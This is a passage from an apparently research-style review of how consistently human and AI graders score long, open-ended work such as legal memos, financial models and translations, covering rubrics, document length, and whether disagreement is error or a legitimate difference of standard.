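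Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, call a rubric analytic if it scores each criterion separately, as opposed to a holistic rubric, which gives a single overall score. Separate scores make a halo effect less likely and let researchers see which criteria graders disagree about.

One disagreement can still change a score a lot. If another grader counted the passing mention of the second site as a comparison, the memo would earn 6 more points and score 75%.

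### Graders who share a rubric

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. AI systems and finance professionals built financial models in Excel, such as a forecast of the returns from buying a company with borrowed money. The professionals took 18 hours on average. The rubrics have up to 140 criteria, and graders choose between several levels instead of yes or no. In the buyout rubric, for example, a model earns 50 points if every reference names a permitted source and its period, 20 if one label is imprecise and 10 if several are ambiguous.

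Two or three trained data annotators graded each AI-made model for ten of the tasks. Their scores correlated at 0.986 with one another and at 0.965 with a lead expert's scores.

These graders were not fully independent, because a finance analyst guided them and checked their scorecards afterwards. Krumdick and colleagues also don't say exactly which scores they correlated. The maximum score differs between types of financial model, so if they used raw totals, that difference alone would produce some correlation.

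A correlation also doesn't show whether one grader is stricter than another, which matters here because a finance expert graded the professionals' models and the annotators graded the AI systems'. The professionals averaged 77.2% and the better AI system, GPT-5.4, averaged 70.9%. If the annotators were a few points stricter than the expert, part of that gap would come from the graders. Comparing the average scores that the expert and the annotators gave to the same models would show whether they were stricter, but Krumdick and colleagues report only correlations.

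Agreement was lower in PRBench, even though its criteria were yes-or-no. On 101 tasks, two experts independently marked which criteria two AI systems' answers met, and their kappa was 0.589. If they marked about half of the criteria as met, they agreed on about 79% of all criteria.

Many of these disagreements cancel out in the total score. If 17 criteria are weighted equally and two experts disagree independently on 20.5% of them, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 11 points out of 100 (√(17 × 0.205) / 17), and the average gap is about 9 points. The gap would be larger if one expert were consistently stricter.

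Akyürek and colleagues also report that the experts' macro F1 was 0.813. For two graders, this is the average of their agreement rates on "met" and "not met". They note that it is higher than the figure for HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark for which physicians wrote criteria for about 5,000 health conversations. Physicians therefore seem to have agreed with each other less often than the lawyers and finance professionals did, although the difference may come from the criteria.

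Some yes-or-no questions require much more judgment than others. Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, apply the same criteria to research reports written by three AI systems. The graders gave the same answer 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but only 14–15% of those asking for a list of items or for depth. They also differed in severity, with Claude giving OpenAI's research system an average of 62% and Gemini giving it 77%.

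Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in RubricsTree, Google's method for grading AI health advice. An expert panel wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, and software picks the relevant ones for each question. An AI grader using these criteria agreed with a separate panel of six experts at a kappa of 0.787. Kappa was 1.00 on answers about a user's own health data and 0.66 on explanations. These figures don't show how well the experts agreed with one another.

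An earlier method, in which an AI grader applied general principles, reached a kappa of only 0.431. In FrontierFinance, too, an AI grader's scores correlated with the human graders' scores at 0.63 with the rubric and 0.20 without it. That difference may overstate the rubric's benefit, because someone without financial expertise wrote the short instructions that replaced it. With the rubric, the AI grader also consistently scored AI work higher than the human graders did.

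Sharing a rubric does not guarantee good agreement. The attorneys who scored legal memos with one reached only 0.44.

### Accepting a rubric and writing one

PRBench's most quoted agreement figure, 93.9%, is the share of rubric criteria that experts approved, and it doesn't measure agreement on scores. After the rubrics were complete, experts who had not written them judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant.

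This is good evidence that few of the criteria are wrong. But a typical rubric has 17 criteria, so about one per rubric is disputed. If the disputed criteria were spread at random, only about a third of rubrics would have none (0.939¹⁷ = 0.34).

The check also didn't cover which criteria reviewers would have added, or whether they would have given the same weights. A reviewer could approve a criterion and still have preferred a different threshold. In one PRBench rubric, on how a bank should keep enough liquid assets in a crisis, an answer needs at least three numerical early-warning triggers to earn the maximum 10 points for that criterion. Specifying three makes the criterion easy to grade consistently, but another banker might have accepted two.

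Agreement on scores was low in the business-case benchmark *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, where three graders each wrote a rubric and applied only their own. All three had training in grading business-school cases. Before writing their rubrics, they read the case, the question and the instructor's model solution, but not the AI's answer.

The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same question differed in length by 3.6 criteria. The scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

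The same graders then reviewed rubrics that an AI had written from the instructors' solutions, and found all of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. They judged all but one to be either closely aligned with their own rubrics or different but still valid. So graders approved some rubrics that differed from what they would have written, and PRBench's reviewers may have done the same.

The evidence is limited because only ten answers had three graders. The scores also combine two kinds of disagreement. Graders may have asked for different things, or they may have asked for the same thing and disagreed about whether the answer contained it.

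In an even smaller study, *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to plan and analyse a search for genes that predict whether lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Two experts rated 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which system had produced each one. For overall quality, the single-grader reliability (ICC) was −0.15.

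The experts' scores differed by only 0.67 points on average. But the outputs were similar in quality, and two people who gave each output a 5 or a 6 at random would differ by just 0.5 points on average. Yao and colleagues note that negative values can occur in small samples when items differ little. With 21 outputs, the upper limit of the confidence interval is roughly 0.3.

The experts rated a common list of aspects, such as study design and validation. Unlike yes-or-no criteria, the list left each expert to decide what good validation looks like. Yao and colleagues work for the company whose software they were testing. The 0.39-point improvement they measured from it was smaller than the average gap between the experts.

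### What agreement on a shared rubric leaves out

Return to the warehouse and suppose that a logistics expert also writes a rubric. This expert cares most about whether the wholesaler will need the space:

- Estimates storage needs over the new lease (+10)
- Explains how the wholesaler could leave the lease early (+5)
- Recommends clearly whether to renew (+5)

Memo A is the one described above. Memo B estimates storage needs, explains how to leave early and states the notice deadline, but leaves the decision to the client.

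| | Property expert's rubric | Logistics expert's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Memo A | 45% | 25% |
| Memo B | 20% | 75% |

Ten graders using the property expert's rubric could all give exactly these scores and prefer memo A, while ten using the logistics expert's rubric could all prefer memo B. A study that used only one rubric would show perfect agreement and would not reveal that the two experts disagree about which memo is better.

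Graders who share a rubric can agree much more closely than graders whose rubrics come from different experts. Suppose the scores for a batch of memos have a variance of 100, of which 50 comes from merit that any expert's rubric would reward, 40 from criteria particular to the rubric used, and 10 from graders applying the same rubric differently. Scores from two graders who share a rubric would then correlate at (50 + 40)/100, or 0.90, compared with 0.50 for two graders using different experts' rubrics.

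However many graders apply the same rubric, the reliability of their average can't exceed 50/90, or 0.56, as a measure of merit that other experts would recognise. A researcher who saw only the 0.90 would miss this limit and conclude that one grader is nearly enough. Three graders reach 0.54 if they share one rubric and 0.75 if each uses a different expert's rubric. The rubric has the same effect as the topic in essay examinations, where a second essay improves reliability more than a second reading of the first.

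These numbers are invented, and the real split is unknown. FrontierFinance measured agreement among several graders using one rubric. The business-case study had several rubrics, but each was applied only by the person who wrote it. Neither design can separate disagreement caused by different rubrics from disagreement caused by graders applying the same rubric differently.

### A design that measures both

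An experiment could do so by having several experts each write a rubric and several graders apply each one. For example:

1. Choose ten briefs and collect four deliverables of varying quality for each.
2. Have three experts independently write a rubric for every brief, before they see any deliverable.
3. Have two other people apply each rubric to all four deliverables. Nobody should grade the same brief with two rubrics, because impressions from the first would carry over.
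4. From each score, subtract the grader's average for that brief, so that hard briefs and strict rubrics don't affect the result.
5. Calculate the correlation between graders who shared a rubric, and the correlation between graders who used different ones.

If the correlations were 0.90 and 0.50, the difference of 0.40 would be the share of variation due to the content of the rubrics, and the 0.10 between 0.90 and 1 would be due to graders applying the same rubric differently. The averages removed in step 4 are worth comparing separately, since a strict rubric can fail work that a lenient one would pass. Each brief needs several deliverables because, with only one, a rubric that is stricter in general looks the same as one that values different things.

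People who didn't write the rubric should do the grading, because its author knows what a vague criterion was meant to cover, while other graders have only the text.

The experiment needs 30 rubrics and 240 gradings. If each grading takes at least 2.5 hours, as in FrontierFinance, the grading alone would take at least 600 hours. Forty deliverables would still give only a rough estimate of how much graders agree. If the correlation between two graders were 0.50, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7.

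As an easier first step, researchers could match up the criteria in the three rubrics and count how many appear in more than one, which requires no grading. They could then ask each expert about the criteria that only the others included. An expert who would now add a criterion had overlooked it, while one who would still leave it out has a different standard.

### What a rubric costs to write

Few studies report how long it takes to write a rubric. In FrontierFinance, Krumdick and colleagues report that a former investment banker and an AI data expert spent about 27.5 hours creating the material for each of the five types of financial model. The paper doesn't report how much of that time went into the rubric, but even the full 27.5 hours is only as long as 11 gradings take.

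Rubrics can also make the work take longer. The professionals who built the financial models had the rubric from the start and took 18.3 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 12.5. Krumdick and colleagues attribute part of the overrun to following a rubric that didn't match the professionals' usual way of working.

Grading costs more when every task needs its own rubric. PRBench has 19,356 criteria. One expert wrote each rubric, a second reviewed and edited it, and an independent expert checked the criteria at the end. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria and involved hundreds of physicians, an approach that Zhang and colleagues consider too expensive to scale. Their own panel reviewed 4,000 questions from real users once and produced criteria that the software can reuse. This spreads the cost over many more answers, but every score then depends on one panel's idea of good advice.

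Commissioning rubrics from several experts adds little to the total hours when each brief has many deliverables. If a rubric takes 5.5 hours to write, a fifth of FrontierFinance's 27.5, and each grading takes 2.5 hours, then ten deliverables with three gradings each take 80.5 hours with one rubric and 91.5 hours with three, or 14% more. For a single deliverable, the totals are 13 and 24 hours.

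## Length and open-endedness as separate causes

Graders usually agree more closely when they have a rubric describing what to look for. But the longest pieces of work often come with the vaguest standards, so it is hard to tell whether length or vagueness causes disagreement. The table lists the cases roughly from shortest to longest. For the last three, the length is the time a professional needed to do the work.

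| Work | Rough length | Standard the graders had | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsies | One slide | Four defined diagnoses | Agreement rate | 70.4% (kappa 0.58) |
| Sentencing cards, 1979 | Seven facts | The judge's own view | Single-grader reliability | 0.45 |
| Comments on poems | Two or three sentences each | Scale from 1 to 5, joint training | Single-grader reliability | 0.76 |
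| Freshman papers, 1961 | One college essay | None | Correlation | 0.31 |
| US law essays, 1968 | Examination answers | No scoring guide | Single-grader reliability | 0.58 |
| Thai bar examination | One examination answer | Model answer and official regulation | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.36 |
| England's school examinations | A whole examination | Mark scheme | Chance of the definitive grade | 0.52–0.96 |
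| Conversations with AI teammates | 30 minutes | Rubric and calibration | Kappa | 0.45–0.64 |
| Journal manuscripts | A full paper | Each journal's own form | Single-grader reliability | 0.34 |
| NeurIPS papers, 2021 | A full paper | Review form and discussion | Agreement rate of committees | 77.0% (kappa 0.34) |
| GDPval | 7 hours' work | Request and a human's version | Agreement rate with half credit | 70.8% (about 0.39 after chance) |
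| Financial models in Excel | 18 hours' work | Rubric with up to 140 criteria | Correlation | 0.986 |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours' work | Brief, freelancer's version, imagined client | Agreement rate | 94.4% (kappa perhaps 0.14–0.35) |

Agreement doesn't fall steadily down the table. The lowest correlation is for ordinary college essays, and the highest is for spreadsheets that took 18 hours to build.

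Many of the figures can't be compared with one another, though:

- The percentages depend on how often graders gave each verdict, so the chance-corrected values in brackets are the better guide.
- The NeurIPS figure compares two committees, and most of the others compare individuals.
- England's figures compare an examiner with a mark that senior examiners had already agreed.
- The two correlations ignore severity, while the reliability for the poems counts it as error.
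- An analyst guided the graders of the financial models, so they were not fully independent.

The table leaves out the insurance audits, which have no reliability figures. Most of the roughly comparable figures lie between 0.3 and 0.6, for items ranging from a microscope slide to a day's work. Even these depend on how much the items in each batch differed in quality.

The hours spent making a piece are also a poor guide to how much a grader has to take in. A 3D animation can take a freelancer days to make and a client seconds to watch.

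### What more text does to a grade

More pages can help a grader in the way that more questions make a test more reliable. Suppose a batch of reports has a variance in merit of 40. A grader's impression of each page has an independent error with a variance of 120, and the grader's severity and taste, which affect every page alike, add another 20. A grade based on n pages then has a reliability of

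40 / (40 + 20 + 120/n)

Reliability is 0.22 for a one-page report, 0.44 for four pages and 0.57 for 12 pages. It can't exceed 0.67, however long the report is, because the grader's taste doesn't average out over more pages.

This assumes that graders read everything. Suppose a long report contains one serious mistake, and any grader who reads that page will fail the report. If two graders each read a random third of the pages, they disagree 44% of the time (2 × 1/3 × 2/3), because only one of them finds the mistake. If each reads a random tenth, they disagree only 18% of the time, and in 81% of cases neither finds it. Agreement therefore falls when graders start to skim and rises again when they read very little, because both usually miss the mistake and pass the report.

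Something like this may have happened at WMT, a yearly machine translation conference whose organisers ask bilingual graders to score translated news articles from 0 to 100. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compares the 2019 and 2020 scores. In 2019 graders saw one sentence at a time and then scored the whole article on a final screen. In 2020 they could see the full article throughout.

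In 2020, agreement fell as articles grew longer. In 2019, it stopped falling for the longest articles, where it was higher than in 2020. Grundkiewicz and colleagues suspect that large blocks of text overloaded the 2019 graders, who fell back on "safe" scores. Consistent with this, the time graders spent on the final score stopped rising once articles passed 20 sentences.

Their kappa can be high just because graders give every article a similar score. It counts two scores as agreeing if they are within 15 points, and it sets chance agreement at 28.6%, which assumes that graders spread their scores evenly from 1 to 100. Two graders who gave every long article between 70 and 85 would get a kappa of 1 even if they couldn't tell the articles apart.

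### One overall score or many small ones

In both years, graders agreed less on their single score for an article than on the average of their sentence scores. For the four languages covered in both years, kappa was 0.30 for article scores and 0.48 for averaged sentence scores in 2019, and 0.34 and 0.41 in 2020. The measure may again explain part of the gap, because averages bunch together and so fall within 15 points of each other more often.

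*LongEval* (2023) also found that graders agreed more on whether long summaries were faithful to their sources when they judged small pieces than when they gave one overall judgment. Nagl lists a study of AI answers to legal questions in which experts' agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when they worked with answers split into separate legal points. Graders seem to benefit from the extra evidence in a long text mainly when the grading method makes them use all of it.

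The quality of a long piece also depends on how well its parts fit together, however. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026), ten professional translators scored Korean translations, with passages shown alone, in a document translated throughout by one system, or in a document assembled from several systems' passages. The average scores were 85.6, 86.1 and 86.9 respectively, so the assembled documents scored no worse than the coherent ones. Yet when raters saw matching passages of both kinds and had to say which was the work of one consistent translator, they chose the coherent one 87.3% of the time.

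The translators doing the rating could see the inconsistency, but they had nowhere to record it because they scored passage by passage. A rubric of many small criteria could likewise miss a contradiction between two chapters of a report, even if its graders agreed closely.

Graders agreed most on average document scores, and least on single passages, when the documents were coherent. Length alone can't explain this, because the patchwork documents had the same form. Graders may be noticing the same problem but blaming different passages. If a translation spells a name in two ways, one grader may mark down the first spelling and another the second, and the difference disappears in the average.

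### When length lowers agreement and when it doesn't

The clearest evidence that agreement falls with length comes from short texts. *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (2020) reports that people who marked errors in translations agreed less as the segments got longer, possibly because of the greater mental load. It cites three earlier studies with the same result. In *The Next Chapter* (2023), graders agreed most on five-sentence stories and least on stories of more than 20 sentences. But the short and long stories came from different collections, so the kind of story may matter as much as the length.

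*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found no such effect. Graders rated how subjective 1,000 texts were, and length did not explain the larger differences between their ratings. The task may account for the contrast, since someone looking for errors has more places to miss one in a longer text, while an impression of how subjective a text is doesn't depend on finding any particular sentence.

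Length can even raise agreement if graders share a bias toward longer answers, as they may in law examinations. The Estonian graders tended to rate longer texts as more subjective, with a correlation of 0.34 between average rating and word count.

### Unstated weights and several good answers

A long report has separate qualities that a grader must combine, and a client rarely says how. Suppose two graders both give a report's analysis 9 out of 10 and its presentation 3. One weights them 80 to 20 and the other 20 to 80:

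0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8

0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2

The two graders give each part of the report the same score, but their overall scores are 3.6 points apart because they weight the parts differently. The gap equals the difference in weights (0.6) times the difference between the two part scores (6), so it would be zero if both parts had the same score.

Over a whole batch, this difference in weighting can lower agreement as much as careless grading does. If the quality of analysis and the quality of presentation are uncorrelated and vary equally, the two graders' totals correlate at only 0.47 (0.32/0.68), even though neither has made an error. If the two qualities correlate at 0.5, the totals correlate at 0.79.

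Adding more parts doesn't by itself make this disagreement worse. If the report had ten sections, and one grader put 80% of the weight on the first five while the other put 80% on the last five, the correlation would still be 0.47. Graders have to weight the parts of a long report, but they disagree here because nobody has stated the weights. A client could remove this disagreement by setting the weights in advance, without shortening the report.

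An open-ended task can also have several acceptable answers. Suppose a shop owner asks a consultant whether to open a second branch, and the consultant's report recommends waiting a year. One grader may consider this sound advice and another an evasion, even though both have read every page.

Several studies hold length roughly constant and vary how much the grading standard leaves to judgment. A point scheme narrowed the spread of marks on German law scripts, and Thai examiners agreed far more closely where the grading regulation was explicit. In *The Next Chapter*, graders of the same stories agreed more on coherence, logic and relatedness to the prompt than on fluency and interest. On fluency, some graders were much stricter about grammar than others.

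Graders still disagree when they have a stated standard. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean graders scored AI answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer worth 5, after half an hour of training. Two graders gave the same score 52.2% of the time and were at least two points apart 17.1% of the time. Random scores would produce 20% and 48%, so the graders did share a standard, but only loosely.

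On this evidence, open-endedness looks like the stronger cause. The German scheme removed about two thirds of the error variance without changing the length of the scripts. The effect of length varies with the task, and its clearest cases involve sentences and short articles.

### Works of similar quality

Graders also disagree more when the works are close in quality, regardless of length or how clear the standard is. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had raters choose between a human and a machine translation, or call a tie, for single sentences and for whole documents. Kappa is typically around 0.3 when raters compare machine translations, but it was lower in three of this study's four conditions. The researchers attribute this partly to the high quality of the machine translations, which were hard to tell from a professional's, particularly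 in single sentences.

The raters seem to have paid attention. The researchers had hidden deliberately bad items among the real ones, and raters missed only one of 40 in the document condition and five of 128 in the sentence condition.

The Korean graders agreed most on the worst answers and progressively less on better ones. Similarly, the NeurIPS committees agreed more on rejections than on acceptances. Some of this pattern could be chance.

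How close two pieces are in quality can make the effect of length look larger or smaller than it is. A longer text can reveal differences that a sentence hides, such as inconsistent terms, which makes the pieces easier to compare. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI systems won most often on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and less often as tasks grew longer. When verdicts mostly favor one side, graders agree more often by chance, so raw agreement could rise with length even if long deliverables were harder to judge.

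### An experiment that separates the causes

Separating length from open-endedness takes an experiment that varies both, with four combinations. One way to run it is the following:

1. Commission a one-page and a ten-page report on each of 90 business questions, from writers of varying ability.
2. Write two sets of grading instructions. The specified set lists the criteria, their weights, the acceptable recommendations and what an adequate report looks like. The open set asks only how good the report is for the client.
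3. Have five graders score every report under each set of instructions. Use different graders for the two sets.
4. Record how long each grader reads, to detect skimming.
5. Compare the graders' typical error in points as well as their reliability, since the long reports may differ more in merit than the short ones.

Both groups of graders see the same reports, so any difference between them must come from the instructions or from chance differences between the graders. The results might look like this (the reliabilities are invented):

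| | Specified standard | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Ten pages | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Here greater length lowers agreement by 0.05 when the standard is clear and by 0.20 when it is open. In an experiment with only the open standard, the whole 0.20 would appear to come from length, although most of that loss occurs only because graders have to supply their own criteria. If instead agreement on ten-page reports were 0.45 under both standards, length would be the main problem, and writing better instructions for long reports would be wasted effort.

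The experiment would need 1,800 gradings, half of them of ten-page reports. With reliabilities around 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two of the four combinations requires about 440 gradings per combination, which five graders for each of 90 reports would provide. Showing that length lowers reliability more under an open standard would take several times as many gradings as this design.

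None of the studies above ran such an experiment, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The translation studies varied the amount of text but kept the task the same, and the law studies varied the standard on scripts of similar length.

GDPval's existing data could give a rough preview of how length and open-endedness each affect agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues have the working time for each task, several graders per deliverable, and graders' opinions on whether the instructions were specific enough (89% said they were). They also repeated part of the benchmark with requests cut to 42% of their original length, which left out details such as where to find data and how to format the result. They report that GPT-5 did worse with the shorter requests, but not whether its graders agreed less. Comparing agreement between the two versions would show how much a vaguer request affects it on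 the same tasks, although the AI's deliverables also changed.

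## When disagreement is error and when it is a difference of standard

The two graders who scored one report 7.8 and 4.2 agreed about each of its parts and differed only in how they weighted them. An agreement statistic does not distinguish that gap from one caused by a grader who skipped half the pages, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

### Two views of a split verdict

In their 2021 book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments of the same problem. The word "unwanted" excludes differences of taste, which they don't object to. They are concerned with organisations whose judgments should be consistent whoever makes them. An insurer's customer doesn't choose the underwriter and a defendant doesn't choose the judge, so the outcome depends on who happens to be assigned, which nobody intended. On this view, if two underwriters price the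 same risk differently, the difference is noise even if both had good reasons, because the company wanted one price.

The philosopher Carole Lee argued in 2012 that people who treat low agreement between peer reviewers as a failure overlook a legitimate cause of it. Reviewers may share values such as novelty, rigour and importance but interpret or weight them differently, as Thomas Kuhn had said scientists do when they choose between theories. Lee argued that a low reliability figure can't show how much disagreement has this cause, and she didn't claim that all of it does.

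A similar argument appears in research on annotation, the labelling of data for AI systems. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) cites Barbara Plank's 2022 work on human label variation among the studies that treat disagreement between annotators as information about the item, so researchers need not remove it.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, take a position between the two camps. They call disagreement noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer. The expected share of each depends on the task. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, while a picture can be ambiguous even with good guidelines. Whether a remark is sexist depends partly on who is judging, and no guidelines can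 define sexism completely.

Kraus and Kroll also warn against forcing people to agree. They cite UCLA researchers who pushed so hard for high agreement when classifying television violence that their coders consistently put a show of funny home videos in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

A long deliverable contains all three kinds of task. Whether a memo states the notice deadline is a matter of fact, whether it covers the main risks is partly a matter of judgment, and whether its advice is wise is largely a matter of judgment. A single agreement rate for the whole memo therefore mixes disagreements that need different treatment.

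Whether disagreement counts as error depends as much on the purpose of the grade as on the task. Suppose two partners in a law firm would each reject drafts that the other would send out. Clients pay for the firm's opinion, so the partners' disagreement is noise in Kahneman's sense, even if both are sensible. But a client who hires two firms to find out where experts differ wants to see that disagreement. Although knowing the purpose settles many cases, examinations remain hard because each candidate needs a single result in a field that accepts several answers.

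### Answer latitude in German examinations

German courts have had to distinguish error from a difference of standard because candidates who fail can sue. Rozek (2023) explains in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht* that until 1991 the Federal Administrative Court largely let examiners decide what was right and wrong. It intervened only when a verdict was completely untenable, and it recognised no general rule against marking a correct answer wrong.

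The Federal Constitutional Court overturned this for examinations that control entry to a profession. Where a question leaves room for different views, examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently with weighty reasons. German lawyers call this room the candidate's answer latitude (*Antwortspielraum*). Courts check whether examiners respected it, using expert witnesses if necessary.

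The rule protects a defensible conclusion but does not determine the mark. Nagl notes that a defensible but weakly argued solution may earn fewer points than a stronger one, and Rozek adds that a candidate can argue a defensible minority view badly. Examiners are also not allowed to penalize the same mistake twice. If a candidate decides an early question wrongly and then reasons correctly from that decision, the later steps are not new errors, although the examiner decides how much weight those steps carry.

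Applying the rule to a point scheme takes some care when a defensible answer means that a later question never arises. Keeping that question's points in the total penalises the candidate, but removing them is too generous, since a shorter answer can then earn full marks. Nagl concludes that the examiner needs a rule for such cases.

A 2018 decision of the Federal Administrative Court, reproduced in Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Prüfungsrecht* (2018), shows where a candidate's latitude in answering ends. A Hamburg candidate who had failed the written part of the second state examination for lawyers objected to the marks on three papers. Two of the papers asked for advice, from a lawyer's point of view, on every legal issue that might help the client. The examiners marked the candidate down for omitting several of these issues. The candidate argued that whether an answer is complete is a question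 of legal expertise, which courts must check in full.

The court rejected this and separated two kinds of judgment:

- Whether a particular statement is right, or at least defensible, depends on the state of legal scholarship. The examiner has no discretion here, and courts check the verdict in full.
- Whether the task called for a particular issue, how persuasive an argument is, how well the answer is built and how much each strength or fault counts are matters for the examiner. Courts check only the limits, such as whether the examiner read the whole answer correctly, applied the same standard to every script and kept out irrelevant considerations.

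The second group covers most of what Lee defends, including different weights for the same qualities. The Thai examiners' dispute over a missing citation would probably belong there too. But each examiner must apply the same standard to every script on a task. German courts thus tolerate differences in severity between examiners and much pattern noise, but they treat occasion noise, such as one examiner being strict on Monday and lenient on Friday, as a fault.

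Rozek bases the examiners' freedom on equal treatment, because a court that regraded one script would have to invent its own standard, which no other candidate had faced. That is a good reason for courts to hold back, but it doesn't answer Kahneman and his co-authors. When two candidates write equally good answers, one can still pass and the other fail because they had different examiners, even if neither examiner broke a rule.

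### Six passes and four fails

Suppose ten graders independently judge a memo that advises a family firm to buy a competitor. Six pass it, and the other four all fail it because it doesn't show what would happen to the firm if the competitor's sales fell. The table compares this memo (C) with two others.

| Memo | Pass | Fail | Reasons for failing it | Majority verdict | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
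| A | 10 | 0 | None | Pass | 100% |
| B | 6 | 4 | Four unrelated ones | Pass | 60% |
| C | 6 | 4 | The same one, four times | Pass | 60% |

A majority vote gives all three memos the same verdict. Kraus and Kroll describe majority voting as a common way to handle disagreement, in which researchers treat the most frequent label as the truth and discard the others. Reporting the share of experts who passed each memo would separate A from B and C, but not B from C. For memo C, both methods omit what is probably the panel's most useful finding, that four experts in ten consider one specific gap disqualifying. The writer could probably fill that gap in an afternoon.

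Independent mistakes would rarely produce the result seen with memo C. If four graders failed a memo by mistake and each picked a fault at random from ten plausible ones, all four would name the same fault once in 1,000 cases (0.1³). Even if one fault were so conspicuous that each grader had a 50% chance of naming it, all four would name it only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

But a shared reason doesn't show who is right. The six may have noticed the missing projection and decided that a short memo doesn't need one. Or they may have overlooked it, and would have failed the memo if they had noticed. In that case the minority is right, and adding graders makes the wrong verdict more likely.

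### Four tests

The graders can judge the memo again after a few weeks, mixed in with others so that they are less likely to recognise it. If each verdict were a weighted coin toss with a 60% chance of a pass, a grader would repeat the first verdict 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and at least nine of the ten graders would do so only about 1.5% of the time. So if nine or ten graders repeat their verdicts, occasion noise is an unlikely explanation for the split. By contrast, the pathologists who reread biopsies months later repeated their own atypia diagnoses only 53% of the time. Repeated verdicts can still be errors, however, because a grader who overlooks the gap once may overlook it every time.

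Asking graders for their reasons helps to distinguish errors from differences of standard. Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to run a small pilot and ask whether each disagreement comes from a flaw in the task, from mistakes or ambiguity in the instructions, or from personal judgment that no clarification would remove. If a grader objects that a memo uses last year's debt figure, anyone can check that against the client's files, whereas an objection that the memo should show a bad year depends on the grader's view of what the client should receive. The NeurIPS area chairs gave reasons of both kinds. Reasons given after a verdict may be rationalisations, so it is better for graders to note faults as they read.

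The graders can then read one another's reasons and judge again. Most of the six should now fail the memo if they had overlooked the missing projection, and keep their verdict if they had already considered it.

Graders may also change their minds to fit in, as members of the NIH panels seem to have done when their scores moved towards each other but not towards those of other panels. Organisers can reduce this by hiding how many graders hold each view. They can also test for it by showing a second group an objection that plainly doesn't apply to the memo. If five of six graders switch after the real objection, and four of six after the one that doesn't apply, most of the switching is conformity.

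German examinations include a version of this test. When a candidate makes a substantiated objection, Nagl explains, the original examiners must reconsider the mark themselves. The test is weak because they are reviewing their own decisions and the objection comes from someone with an obvious interest. In the Hamburg case, reconsideration raised one of the three marks by one point, which was not enough for the candidate to pass.

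To find out whether graders fall into stable groups, the organisers need more memos. Suppose the same ten graders receive a second memo with the same gap, and four of them fail it. If the fails were random, the chance that they came from the same four people who failed the first memo would be 1 in 210. A memo without the gap is also a useful check, because if those four fail it more often than their colleagues, they may just be stricter in general.

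The readers of the 1961 freshman essays fell into groups of this kind, but the groups didn't match their professions. Researchers who try many ways of dividing graders will always find one that appears to work, so they should confirm any grouping on memos they didn't use to find it.

Even together, these tests can't show that a standard is legitimate. Graders who dislike untidy handwriting could mark it down every time, say so openly, refuse to change their minds and form a stable group. German courts avoid this problem by asking what the field accepts and which considerations are relevant to the examination. For a memo, the client can often decide. If the family firm says it needs to see a bad year, the four graders were right, and the next instructions should include that requirement.

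It is unclear whether anyone has run all four tests on long deliverables, so we don't know how much of the disagreement in GDPval or at NeurIPS is error. A kappa of 0.34 or 0.39 is consistent with either a large or a small share of error.

### What each view implies for the number of graders

If disagreement is error, the purpose of a panel is to cancel it, and the organisers need enough graders for the average or the majority to be reliable. If disagreement reflects different standards, the panel is a sample of opinion, and they need enough graders to estimate the split. Take a memo that 60% of all qualified graders would pass, and that the other 40% would fail for one shared reason:

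| Graders | Chance that the majority passes it | Typical error in the estimated share of passes | Chance that at least two graders raise the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 28 points | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 22 points | 66% |
| 11 | 75% | 15 points | 97% |
| 25 | 85% | 10 points | Over 99% |

The second column looks like progress if the memo deserves to pass, but if the four in ten graders who would fail it have a defensible standard, the column shows how reliably a larger panel outvotes them.

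Estimating the split precisely takes many graders, because the error falls only with the square root of their number. Detecting a serious objection takes far fewer. If 40% of graders would raise the objection, a single grader has a 60% chance of not mentioning it. With five graders, two or more raise it about two thirds of the time, which is enough to show the organisers that it isn't one person's quirk.

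The choice of graders matters more if disagreement is a difference of standard. Kraus and Kroll ask whether the people who label the data represent the population whose judgment counts. If lenders tend to want the bad-year projection and lawyers tend not to, a panel of ten lawyers might pass the memo unanimously. A larger panel of lawyers would only make that result look more certain. Organisers who know of such groups should recruit from each.

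### Keeping the split in the results

Many AI benchmarks still reduce several verdicts to one. Korn and Welty (2026) studied the effects of this in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They used existing datasets in which many people had rated short texts, such as social media comments, for qualities like toxicity or offensiveness. From these they simulated comparisons between two AI systems that differed, with 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item, and checked how often the difference was statistically significant.

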